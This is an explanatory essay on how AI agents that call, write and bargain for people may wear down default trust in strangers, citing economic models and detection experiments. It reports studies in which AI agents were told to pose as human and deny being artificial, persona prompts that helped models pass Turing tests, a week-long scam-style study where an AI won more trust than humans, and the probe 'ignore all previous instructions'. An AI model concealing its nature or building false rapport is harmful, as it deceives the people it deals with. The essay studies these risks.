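# AI agents and the trust people extend to human strangers

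## What do people assume about a stranger who calls or writes?

People routinely deal with strangers without checking who they are. They answer calls from unknown numbers, reply to emails and quote prices to anyone who asks, and much commerce depends on their willingness to do so. AI systems can now make those calls, write the emails and negotiate the prices. Whether this will make people less willing to trust strangers is an open question that depends partly on what people assume about strangers now.

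Suppose a small garage gets a call from an unfamiliar number. The caller asks the price of new front brake pads for a ten-year-old hatchback and whether Thursday is free. The mechanic looks up the price and quotes it without asking for a name. She has assumed that the caller is human. She has also assumed that the caller is accountable, meaning that somebody could find this person and hold them responsible for what they say and do. Finally, she has assumed that the caller is acting in good faith, and so has a car that needs brake pads and is not collecting prices for the garage across the road.

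In most of the United States, a stranger who calls may now be a machine. A customer looking for a garage can tap a button and fill in a form, and Google then phones several nearby businesses and emails back the quotes, typically within about half an hour. According to Google's advice to businesses, the service is unavailable in five states, and a business can stop the calls by asking during one. Meta's assistant, Muse, also phones US businesses for paying subscribers, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*.

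Software of this kind is an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as calling, emailing or bargaining, with little human direction at each step. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the brake pad example, the principal is the customer who filled in the form, even though Google places the call and the customer never hears it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, reserving "agentic" for long-running systems that remember past interactions and adapt to them. A system that keeps no record of the garage after the call is still an agent in the wider sense, and the mechanic would not notice whether it kept one.

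### How the assumptions come apart

The mechanic makes her three assumptions together, and with most callers they hold together. They need not.

Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, had a minivan with a warning light on. He asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to book a service, and it phoned two dealerships and found a time that suited his calendar. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, relays Woodward's account that Gemini disclosed on the call that it was an AI, and that businesses can opt out of such calls. Woodward is an executive describing his own product, so his example can't be taken as typical of AI callers. It is still a clear example of an AI call in which the dealerships could tell what was calling, a real company was responsible for the call, and the request was genuine.

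A caller may be unaccountable even when people's other assumptions about him are correct. Suppose a man calls a garage from a withheld number and books a brake repair for Thursday without giving his name. He sincerely wants the repair, but he doesn't turn up. The garage has lost an hour and has nobody to complain to.

UN News (2026) reported in July that traffickers lure hundreds of thousands of people a year with offers of work abroad, then hold them captive and force them to run online scams. The victims come from more than 80 countries, and recruiters look for good English speakers, often with degrees. People who receive the scam messages are corresponding with a human being, but they will almost certainly never trace that person or the boss behind them. The messages are not sent in good faith, but the fault lies with the boss, since the person typing may want no part in the scam.

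Human callers who are easy to find can also be misleading. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, agreed to a $5.7 million settlement with the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator. The company was already under a 2022 order about earlier sales claims. The FTC alleged that it had since failed, among other things, to stop its employees from misleading potential customers into thinking that paid products would help improve their credit scores. Leibo and colleagues use the word "addressability" for the practical side of accountability, meaning that others can identify a party, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. People are addressable through their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies through their registrations and headquarters. Dun & Bradstreet is about as addressable as a business can be, which did not guarantee honest sales calls but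 did make it possible for $3.7 million to go to refunds.

People who get an email with Alice's name on it assume that Alice decided to send it, as the software researcher Martin Monperrus points out. Few of them care whether a person typed every word. If an assistant writes "I'd love to meet" over her signature when she hasn't decided to send that, the assumption is wrong, even though Alice is easy to find and might enjoy the meeting. Monperrus thinks the rational response is to distrust every message, but that seems too strong while most such messages still come from people who mean them.

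### Why believing strangers usually pays

The best-known account of why people believe each other so readily is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*. On this account, the mechanic believes her caller without weighing up whether he is honest. She does not consider that he might be lying until something prompts her to, such as a warning or a detail that makes no sense, and doubting him then takes effort.

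Levine thinks this habit serves people well, partly because honesty is common. His research summary, *Deception and Deception Detection*, reports that most people rarely lie and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. People are also bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies in which people without special training judged whether statements were true. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, they recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies because they leaned towards judging statements true.

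Those two percentages are enough to show why nobody should want to judge every caller this way. Levine and Hee Sun Park proposed a simple formula for overall accuracy:

accuracy = (share of messages that are honest × accuracy on truths) + (share that are lies × accuracy on lies)

The formula gives an accuracy of 54% when half of all messages are lies, as in many experiments, and about 60% when 95% are honest. But someone who believes every message would be right 95% of the time in the second case. On these figures, believing everything is more accurate than judging each message once more than about 55% of messages are honest, and the share in ordinary life is surely well above that.

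The comparison somewhat understates people's judgement, since participants in these experiments often have little to go on besides a speaker's manner. Levine (2021) notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people do much better when they can check facts, ask about motives or draw on what they already know. But checking takes time. Suppose the garage needed two minutes to verify each caller, and one caller in a hundred was lying. The mechanic would spend more than three hours to catch that one, while a false enquiry about brake pads wastes only a couple of minutes. Checking makes more sense if the stranger asks her to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account. Levine likewise argues that trust is an advantage where people are mostly honest and being deceived does little harm.

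The 54% figure probably overstates how well people detect a stranger who misrepresents what he is, because experimenters had asked those judges to look for lies, which itself prompts suspicion. Levine's favourite counterexample is the confederate, a research assistant who poses as another participant in a study. Real participants almost never suspect the confederate, and Levine writes that their accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". An AI agent that does not disclose that it is an AI is in much the same position, because the person on the other end has been given no reason to suspect it. When people do catch a lie in daily life, they usually catch it afterwards, from evidence or a confession.

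The evidence suggests that making people warier does not make them more discerning. In Levine's experiments, people whom researchers had warned about possible deception caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) found that participants whom they had put in a distrustful frame of mind even rated truth-tellers as *more* deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this finding because the cues that distrustful people rely on, such as averted eyes, are unrelated to lying. Using them should reduce accuracy to chance, not below it, unless the speakers in the study were unusual. Either way, greater suspicion leads people to disbelieve more honest strangers.

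*Response* (Stel and van Dijk, 2021) describes a rival to truth-default theory called the adaptive lie detector account. On that view, people judge each time whether someone is being honest. When they lack reliable cues, they make an educated guess that the person is honest, because most communication is. Both accounts predict the same behaviour from the mechanic today, but their predictions may differ if dishonest callers become more common. If she is guessing from the odds, her trust should fall as soon as she thinks the odds have changed, whereas if she believes by default, she may keep believing callers until particular calls give her reason to stop. Nobody has settled which account is right, and the answer affects how quickly trust between strangers could erode.

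### What has kept strangers honest enough

Default trust is reasonable only while most strangers deserve it. That proportion has stayed high partly because talking to people takes time. Someone who spends eight hours a day on three-minute calls, without a break, reaches 160 people. Even Levine's prolific liars run into that limit, which is presumably one reason scam operations have needed so many captive workers. AI agents remove the limit, so deceiving many people no longer requires many workers.

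The other restraints act on the caller. Most people would be embarrassed to be caught lying by the person they are talking to. In *AI and Trust*, a talk published in 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier lists four systems that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws, and security technologies. He argues that morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, the kind people have in a friend whose intentions they know, while laws and security technologies support a more impersonal trust based on reliability and predictability. The post office, for example, will carry a parcel for anyone, and the sender doesn't need to know anything about the postman's character.

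Schneier argues that only impersonal trust can grow to the size of a modern society. He gives the example of taxi driving, which used to be among the most dangerous jobs in the country. He credits Uber with changing that by keeping driver and passenger under constant surveillance and having them rate each other. The example slightly blurs his distinction between personal and impersonal trust, because a star rating is a reputation, though one that a company stores and enforces. The distinction is still useful for understanding the mechanic at the garage, who has no personal relationship with her caller. She trusts the caller partly because of the law and the telephone company's records, and partly because she feels that a person with a pleasant voice would be ashamed to waste her time.

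Schneier worries that people will mistake AI systems for friends when they are services, because a system that talks like a person encourages people to treat it as one. He mainly means the assistants people use themselves, but someone who answers a call from an AI agent can make the same mistake. A warm voice suggests that the caller has a conscience and can feel embarrassed, but an AI caller is restrained by its training and by whatever laws, company policies and technical limits bind its makers and whoever it acts for. Leibo and colleagues also point out that deceptions that exploit trust in strangers and institutions don't require a long relationship, only a social identity that is convincing for a moment.

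### Trust in people, in the telephone and in AI

Schneier calls the impersonal kind of trust "social trust". The term is also used more broadly for the willingness to deal with strangers without checking them first, whatever that willingness rests on. The broader sense is more useful for asking what AI agents might do to trust, because people can grow warier even if no law changes. Surveys measure social trust, which psychologists often call generalized trust, by asking whether most people can be trusted. Earlier work had found that trusting people believe others more often without being any better at detecting lies, but the 2025 paper *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found no evidence of a link between trust and people's intuitive judgements of what is true. So a person's answer to the survey question is a poor guide to how that person will treat any particular caller.

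Trust in a channel, such as the telephone, is different from trust in people. The FCC, which regulates telephone service in the United States, tells people not to answer calls from unknown numbers and never to assume that an unexpected call is legitimate. They should hang up and call back on a number they can verify. This is sensible advice because scammers can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, and someone can follow it while still thinking that nearly everyone is decent. The garage cannot follow it, because new customers call from unknown numbers.

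Trust in AI systems is different again. When Woodward let Gemini ring the dealerships, he relied on an AI to get the facts right and to act in his interest. Schneier's doubts about assistants apply here, since a recommended hotel might be the best deal or the one that pays a kickback. The person who answered at the dealership didn't need an opinion on whether Gemini was serving Woodward well. Someone in that job might hang up on every machine and still be happy to talk to human strangers. Or, after a year of accurate and polite automated calls, the same person might come to prefer them and start to have doubts about human callers.

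## How can one sender's deception cost everyone else trust?

A caller who lies to a garage wastes the mechanic's time. He may also hurt honest callers, because the mechanic can't tell who is honest and may stop answering unknown numbers. Whether she does depends on how many of her callers are honest and what each kind of call is worth to her.

Suppose that a recipient gains b by answering a genuine contact, loses c by answering a bad one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring either. She can't tell the two apart beforehand. If q is the share of contacts that are genuine, answering brings her, on average,

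q × b − (1 − q) × c

which is above zero only when

q > c / (b + c)

If the recipient gains b = 4 from answering a genuine contact and loses c = 1 from answering a bad one, answering is worthwhile only when q, the share of contacts that are genuine, is above 0.20. Suppose 100 genuine and 300 bad contacts arrive in a month. Then q is 0.25, and she answers because she gains 400 and loses 300. If bad senders make 150 more contacts, q falls to about 0.18. She would now lose 450 and gain 400 by answering everything, so she stops answering anyone, including the genuine senders, whose behavior hasn't changed.

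The recipient starts losing before honest senders do. Each bad contact takes 1 from her, so once there are 400, she loses nothing by giving up. Until then honest senders get through every time, and after that they lose everything at once, perhaps with little warning.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a real enquiry about brake pads is worth $100 to the garage and a false one wastes $2 of the mechanic's time, she should keep answering even if only one caller in forty is genuine. But suppose an email asks her to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account. Acting promptly might save $20 of trouble if the request is real and lose $20,000 if it is false, so she should comply without checking only if more than 99.9% of such requests are real.

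AI can worsen both sides of this comparison. Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue in *The End of Trust* that fraudsters used to have to choose between deceiving a few people convincingly and many people crudely, because a convincing approach could take weeks of research on the victim. AI agents can do that research for thousands of people at once. If so, the share of genuine contacts falls and the average bad contact does more harm, both of which raise the threshold.

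Real channels rarely fail as suddenly as this one. People use spam filters and voicemail, or ask a question before committing themselves, which takes some effort but keeps the channel open. They also recognise some senders. A garage that ignores unknown numbers will still hear from its regular customers but will lose strangers, which is hardest on a new business with no regulars yet. Recipients with the most to gain will also keep answering after others have stopped, so the number of answered calls should fall gradually.

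No one knows q either. People guess it from their own experience and the news, and those who have stopped answering get no evidence that callers have improved.

Bad senders also respond when people stop answering, and their response depends heavily on the cost of each contact. Suppose an answered call is worth $10 to a fraudster. If each call costs $1 to make, he needs one person in ten to answer, and he will give up when fewer do. If an AI agent makes the call for a cent, one answer in a thousand is enough. A channel in which calls are expensive can recover because the worst callers leave when people stop picking up, but fraudsters who can call for a cent will keep calling long after most people have stopped answering.

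### Used cars and common pastures

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a similar problem with used cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them rather than accept that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to sell. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to buyers, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car left is still worth only three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no cars sell. Akerlof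 concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

Unlike a car buyer, a mechanic deciding whether to pick up the phone can't offer a lower price for a doubtful call; she can only answer it or not. But honest callers can withdraw much as the owners of good cars do. If fewer garages answer, customers who can easily walk in will stop phoning, while a caller whose calls cost almost nothing will carry on. The share of genuine calls then falls even if nobody makes more bad ones.

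Zafar and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument to online marketplaces, freelance sites and rental platforms. They think users will withdraw once they can no longer confidently tell real participants from synthetic ones, even if few are synthetic. That seems too strong, because the recipient in the threshold model can never tell which of her contacts are genuine, yet she answers as long as enough of them are.

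Bad senders also need people to keep answering, but each has an incentive to send more rather than hold back. They face the same problem as herders who share a pasture, where each herder gains by adding an animal but all of them bear the loss of grass. Suppose thirty firms each make ten of the 300 bad contacts. If one firm makes five more, the genuine share falls from 25% to 24.7%, people keep answering, and that firm is better off. Every other firm can reason the same way. If all thirty make five more, there are 450 bad contacts and nobody answers any of them.

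Each of these firms is drawing down trust, meaning that it gains from people's default trust in a way that leaves them less willing to trust the next stranger. Economists call the loss to honest senders an externality, a harm that an action imposes on people who had no part in it. Conversely, Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group, so an honest caller who takes extra care mainly improves the reputation of other callers. Herders who share a pasture have a reason to agree on limits because they have to live off the same land next year. Fraudsters have less reason to hold back, because they can move to email once people stop trusting phone calls.

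Spam illustrates how far other people's losses can exceed a deceptive sender's gains. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million. For every dollar of revenue, other people lost about $100. This ratio understates the harm because it compares worldwide revenue with American costs alone. The costs would also have been much higher if companies had not already spent heavily on filters. The estimate doesn't measure how far people's trust in email fell, which the Pew Research Center asked about more directly in its surveys on spam.

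### When a careful message costs nothing

People who can't check on a stranger can still notice how much effort the stranger has made. Suppose the garage advertises for an assistant and gets a letter that discusses the old vans mentioned in the advert. The letter is a signal, an action that gives the recipient evidence about the sender because it would be harder for an insincere sender to do. Someone who wants this job has already read the advert and can write the letter quickly, whereas an applicant to 300 garages would have to read 300 adverts.

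The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. As an invented example, suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $5, and writing it takes effort equivalent to $2 for a suitable applicant and $8 for an unsuitable one. Only the suitable applicant will write one, so the employer can learn from who sends a letter even if its contents are of no use to her. If an AI system writes the same letter for either applicant for a cent, both will send one and she will learn nothing from it, even if neither applicant lies.

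Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for small online jobs. They had data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote an application from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

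Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade applications on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and an application got no marks on them if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another of their own. The site's records also showed how long workers took to apply after first opening a job post.

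Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on an application, but employers could learn something from even that little effort. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored applications and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. By 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15.

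Applications that workers wrote with the site's button scored higher, averaging 11.9 out of 18, against 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT. Among those AI-written applications, though, the ones that had taken workers longer scored lower. Scores varied more in the later period than before, but a high score no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well, so employers stopped caring about the differences.

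Many other things changed after 2022, so Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would have happened if applications had carried no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more. Able workers tended to need higher pay, which hurt their chances when employers had little to compare except price. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight.

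Even in that extreme case, the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. Without the signal, employers hired weaker workers but paid them less, so employers were about as well off as before. Good workers bore most of the loss. This is much milder than the collapse in Akerlof's example, probably because most applicants still wanted the job and could do useful work for the pay.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) shows more clearly how the tool affected people who hadn't used it. It covers 5.8 million applications on the same site in the months around the button's launch. Workers used the button for about one application in six. Yet the correlation between how tailored an application was and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%, and it also fell for applications that workers wrote without the button. Some of those workers were surely using ChatGPT instead, but an employer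 who couldn't tell the difference would have given the same reduced credit to someone who had written every word herself.

Employers reacted within the first month, and those who had hired recently reacted more strongly. That looks more like judging from the odds than believing by default until a particular message raises suspicion. It isn't a clean test of the two accounts, because someone comparing fifty bids, unlike a mechanic answering the phone, is already weighing them up.

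Employers also began to rely more on workers' records. The correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and hearing from an employer rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no record. It may not have helped employers much either, since reputation and the other characteristics they could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability in Galdin and Silbert's estimates. The Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin has suggested better substitutes, including live interviews and paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. These take time and money that a good letter used to save. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the button's launch.

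AI use by applicants probably makes them harder to judge in some settings than in others. Experiments by Bo Cowgill and co-authors, which Columbia Business School reported on in 2025, found a real but modest effect. When applicants used AI, evaluators became 4–9% less able to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

### Counterfeit money and counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) compared AI systems that pass for human with forged money. He wrote that societies punished counterfeiters harshly because forgery undermines the trust on which society depends, and that anyone can now make counterfeit people. He wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on, and to hold AI companies liable for misuse of their products. He also proposed a kind of watermark, like the pattern that makes banknotes hard to copy.

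The argument rests on a habit that Dennett had studied for decades. People readily adopt what he called the "intentional stance" towards anything that talks sensibly, explaining its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires. He thought even experts could hardly resist doing this. John Danaher, a philosopher of law, sets out the next steps of the argument in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. People can no longer assume they are dealing with a person, so they have to keep checking, and eventually that may stop working. Meanwhile, the companies that control the systems can exploit people's readiness to trust them. Some people will be manipulated and others will give up paying attention, and Dennett thought democracy could not survive either outcome.

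Several readers of *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, thought Dennett had undermined his own argument. On his theory, a chatbot more or less has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them, so they questioned what was counterfeit about it. But Dennett never held that everything with beliefs is a person. And as Danaher notes, a powerful company could use large numbers of artificial callers to manipulate people whether or not the callers had minds.

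The comparison with money is easier to dispute. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubts that forged money did society much harm. It mainly threatened the ruler, who wanted taxes paid in a currency he controlled, and where gold and silver were scarce, forged coins sometimes helped people trade. Commenting on a post that made this point, Tim Worstall distinguished two offences. Some forgers used cheaper metal, which destroyed confidence in coins, while others used the proper metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which deprived the king of his fee.

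Danaher builds on Worstall's distinction to ask whose interests are at stake now. He suspects that many educated people, himself included, fear AI partly because it threatens their advantages, and he cites early studies in which less skilled workers gained most from using it. The simulation of Freelancer.com partly fits this suspicion, since the ablest workers lost and the least able gained. But the ablest workers were also the most likely to do the job well, so it is hard to welcome their losses as just a reduction in privilege. A self-interested fear can still be correct, and Danaher accepts that his criticism doesn't refute Dennett's worries about manipulation.

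Schliesser makes a different objection that bears more directly on trust. He argues that fear of deception can make people overreact and that this can destroy the benefits of open networks. The threshold model supports his argument. With 100 genuine contacts and 300 bad ones, the recipient is better off answering. If alarming news stories persuade her that only 15% of contacts are genuine, she will stop, and honest senders will no longer be able to reach her, just as if fraudsters had made another 150 calls. Dennett's essay could have had a little of this effect on anyone who took it seriously.

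Still, the comparison with money holds for dishonest agents, which are like coins made of cheap metal. A shopkeeper who has accepted a few of those will look hard at the next customer's money, even if it is good. Schliesser's examples of useful forgeries are mostly coins that people were content to keep using, but few people would want to keep answering fraudulent calls.

### Does an honest agent do the same damage?

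Suppose an AI agent phones a garage for a real customer and tells no lies about the car, but doesn't mention that it is an AI. This is different from outright fraud because the garage gets the business it was hoping for, even if it mistakes the caller for a person.

The threshold model counts a call like this as genuine. In the earlier example, the recipient stopped answering because 100 genuine contacts came with 450 bad ones in a month. If 50 customers who would never have phoned now send honest agents, 150 of the 600 contacts are genuine. That brings the genuine share back up to 0.25, and human callers can get through again.

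Honest agents can also exhaust people's patience, because they make it so easy to ask. Suppose drivers who need brake pads used to phone two garages each and book with one, so half of all enquiries led to a booking. If their agents phone ten garages each, only one enquiry in ten does. If a garage gains 4 from a booking and loses 1 on a fruitless enquiry, as before, the booking rate has fallen from well above the threshold of 0.20 to well below it, even though every caller wants brake pads. Announcing that the caller is an AI wouldn't reduce the number of calls, but it would let the mechanic keep answering human customers while sending the agents to a recorded price list.

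Something similar seems to have happened to job applications. Most people who used AI to apply on Freelancer.com were presumably looking for work in good faith, but they still made other people's careful letters count for less. Telling recipients about the AI use might restore some of that value. According to the abstract of *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

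Some messages are valuable to the recipient mainly because a person made the effort to write them. A politician who gets 500 individual letters about a hospital closure learns that 500 people cared enough to write. Suppose instead that one campaigner's agent wrote them all, with the signatories' permission, and that everything they say about the hospital is true. The politician has still learned much less than she thinks, because the signatories only had to agree to the letters.

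An undisclosed agent can do further harm if the recipient finds out. A mechanic who discovers that last week's pleasant customer was a machine has lost no money on the brake pads, but she now knows that she can't recognise an AI by its voice. If she associates AI callers with fraud, she may believe that fewer callers are genuine and trust the next person who phones less. The damage is probably greatest when people catch some of these agents and are left wondering about the rest, since an agent that is never discovered causes no suspicion of this kind and one that everybody recognises at once deceives nobody.

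## Can people tell an AI agent from a person?

The harm an undisclosed AI agent does depends partly on whether people notice it. In text conversations lasting a few minutes, they mostly don't, and they also mistake many real people for machines. In 2025, people were better at telling AI from humans when listening to live voices than when reading text, but they did no better with short recordings.

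In the experiment closest to an ordinary encounter, nobody was told to expect an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work in online groups of three, talking only by text for ten minutes. Some groups ranked items by their usefulness for surviving in the cold, some debated a dilemma about self-driving cars, and some invented a film plot. The researchers told everyone they would be working with other participants, but in many groups one or two of the three members were AI agents with names like Kevin and Stuart, instructed to write casually, make occasional mistakes and never admit to being artificial.

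Afterwards the participants said what they thought each teammate was, which produced 1,572 judgments.

| | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

The 31.7% means little without the 27.6%, because someone who called every teammate an AI would catch all the agents. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

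d′ = z(share of AIs called AI) − z(share of humans called AI)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. Someone who labelled 69% of AIs and 31% of humans as AI would have a d′ of about 1, and someone who was guessing would have a d′ of 0. In this experiment, after a small statistical correction, z was −0.476 for AIs and −0.593 for humans, so d′ was 0.117. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.007 to 0.257, so the participants may have been guessing, and any ability they had to tell AIs from humans was slight.

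About 44% of the teammates that participants judged were AI. When participants called a teammate an AI, they were right 47% of the time, barely better than picking a teammate at random. Participants who knew more about AI did no better, and no age group or education level did better than the others.

On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the agents slightly less human than the people (5.10 against 5.40) and slightly less trustworthy (5.22 against 5.47). But an agent's manner affected trust more than the fact that it was an agent. Agents instructed to be supportive averaged 5.57 for trust, a little above the real people, while agents instructed to disagree averaged 4.87.

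### Why people missed what software could find

Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model to identify AI agents from the wording and timing of chat messages, then tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups of two humans and one AI, the model identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without the timing. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the humans did. They also scored higher on a standard measure of how conversational language is.

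The participants relied on other cues, such as how fast a teammate replied and whether the replies seemed scripted. They tended to take quick answers as a sign of a machine and chatty language as a sign of a person. Reply speed did not distinguish humans from agents within the same group, and chattiness misled participants because the agents were chattier than the humans. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found in 2023 that people's rules of thumb for spotting AI-written text were unreliable. The newer experiment extends that result to live conversation, where one might expect people to do better.

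The comparison with software is a little unfair to the participants, because the model had learned from labelled examples of these particular agents, while each participant had one conversation and no feedback. A different agent would leave different traces. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave general-purpose language models pairs of dialogues without training them for the task, and the best model identified the human dialogue about 78% of the time. That is far better than chance, but a garage that screened enquiries this way would still turn away many real customers.

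### When people know one of the two is a machine

The participants may have failed because they had not been warned. In a Turing test, the interrogator knows that a machine is taking part, so a lack of warning can't explain a failure. In the standard version, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person.

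In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. In a second experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, interrogators still picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games.

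Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they should have been wrong only about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen think interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can fit the idea of a person better than an actual person does. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

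Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When they were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rate at which interrogators judged them human fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. However, the longer instructions take very little work to write, and anyone who wants an agent to pass for human can reuse them.

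Most interrogators made small talk, which was a poor test. Those who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried either. A mechanic who tested her callers this way would soon lose customers.

Results elsewhere are similar, though people do somewhat better in some versions. In an earlier online game with more than 1.5 million players, summarised in *Who are you?* (2026), people talked to one partner for two minutes and judged correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a language model would struggle with Finnish language and culture, but in 36 games the judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that the length of a group discussion had no significant effect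 on how well people could tell whether it was AI-written or real.

### Voices

In 2025, people could still recognize most AI voice systems in live conversation by the rhythm of their speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, usually for less than a minute, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. Listeners judged the systems to be human only 7–31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems made sense, but their intonation was too regular, they rarely hesitated and they conveyed little emotion. Those systems are more than a year old, so the figures probably overstate how well people would recognize the best current ones.

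Recordings are much harder to judge. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with more than 1,200 people in which listeners were right 73% of the time, but the samples came from older systems. In 2025, Barrington and colleagues tested AI copies of more than 200 people's voices. Listeners could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time they thought the copy and the original were the same person.

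In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark any parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance when the whole recording was synthetic, yet they rated qualities such as expressiveness differently for real and synthetic speech. As in the text experiment, people had some sense of a difference, but it didn't lead them to the correct answer.

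Only one of these experiments used the kind of calls that worry regulators. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 invented scam calls, half of them in AI voices. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the exact figures don't deserve much weight. The speakers also read from scripts with the "ums" written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

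Live conversation is probably harder to fake because the system has to react to what someone has just said. Li and colleagues found some support for this when software reading out both sides of a prepared dialogue fooled listeners more often than most of the live systems did. Results from recordings are therefore a better guide to automated calls that play a fixed message, while results from live conversations are a better guide to agents that haggle over a price. Video may add further clues. People who spotted the agent on live video calls for *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) mentioned its voice, the strange movement of its mouth and its habit of echoing their phrases, though others never realised they were talking to an agent.

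### A week of messages

All of those encounters lasted minutes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could pass as a person for a week, as it would have to in a romance scam. The 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were people. One partner was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

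By the end, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants did so for the AI and four did so for the human.

These results are alarming, but they don't show that an AI would beat a professional scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who fitted the conversations into their normal working day. Participants sent at least 70% of their messages to the AI. The apps also differed, as the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game. And agreeing to try a free app takes much less trust than handing over savings. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can sustain a friendship with a stranger for a week without being caught.

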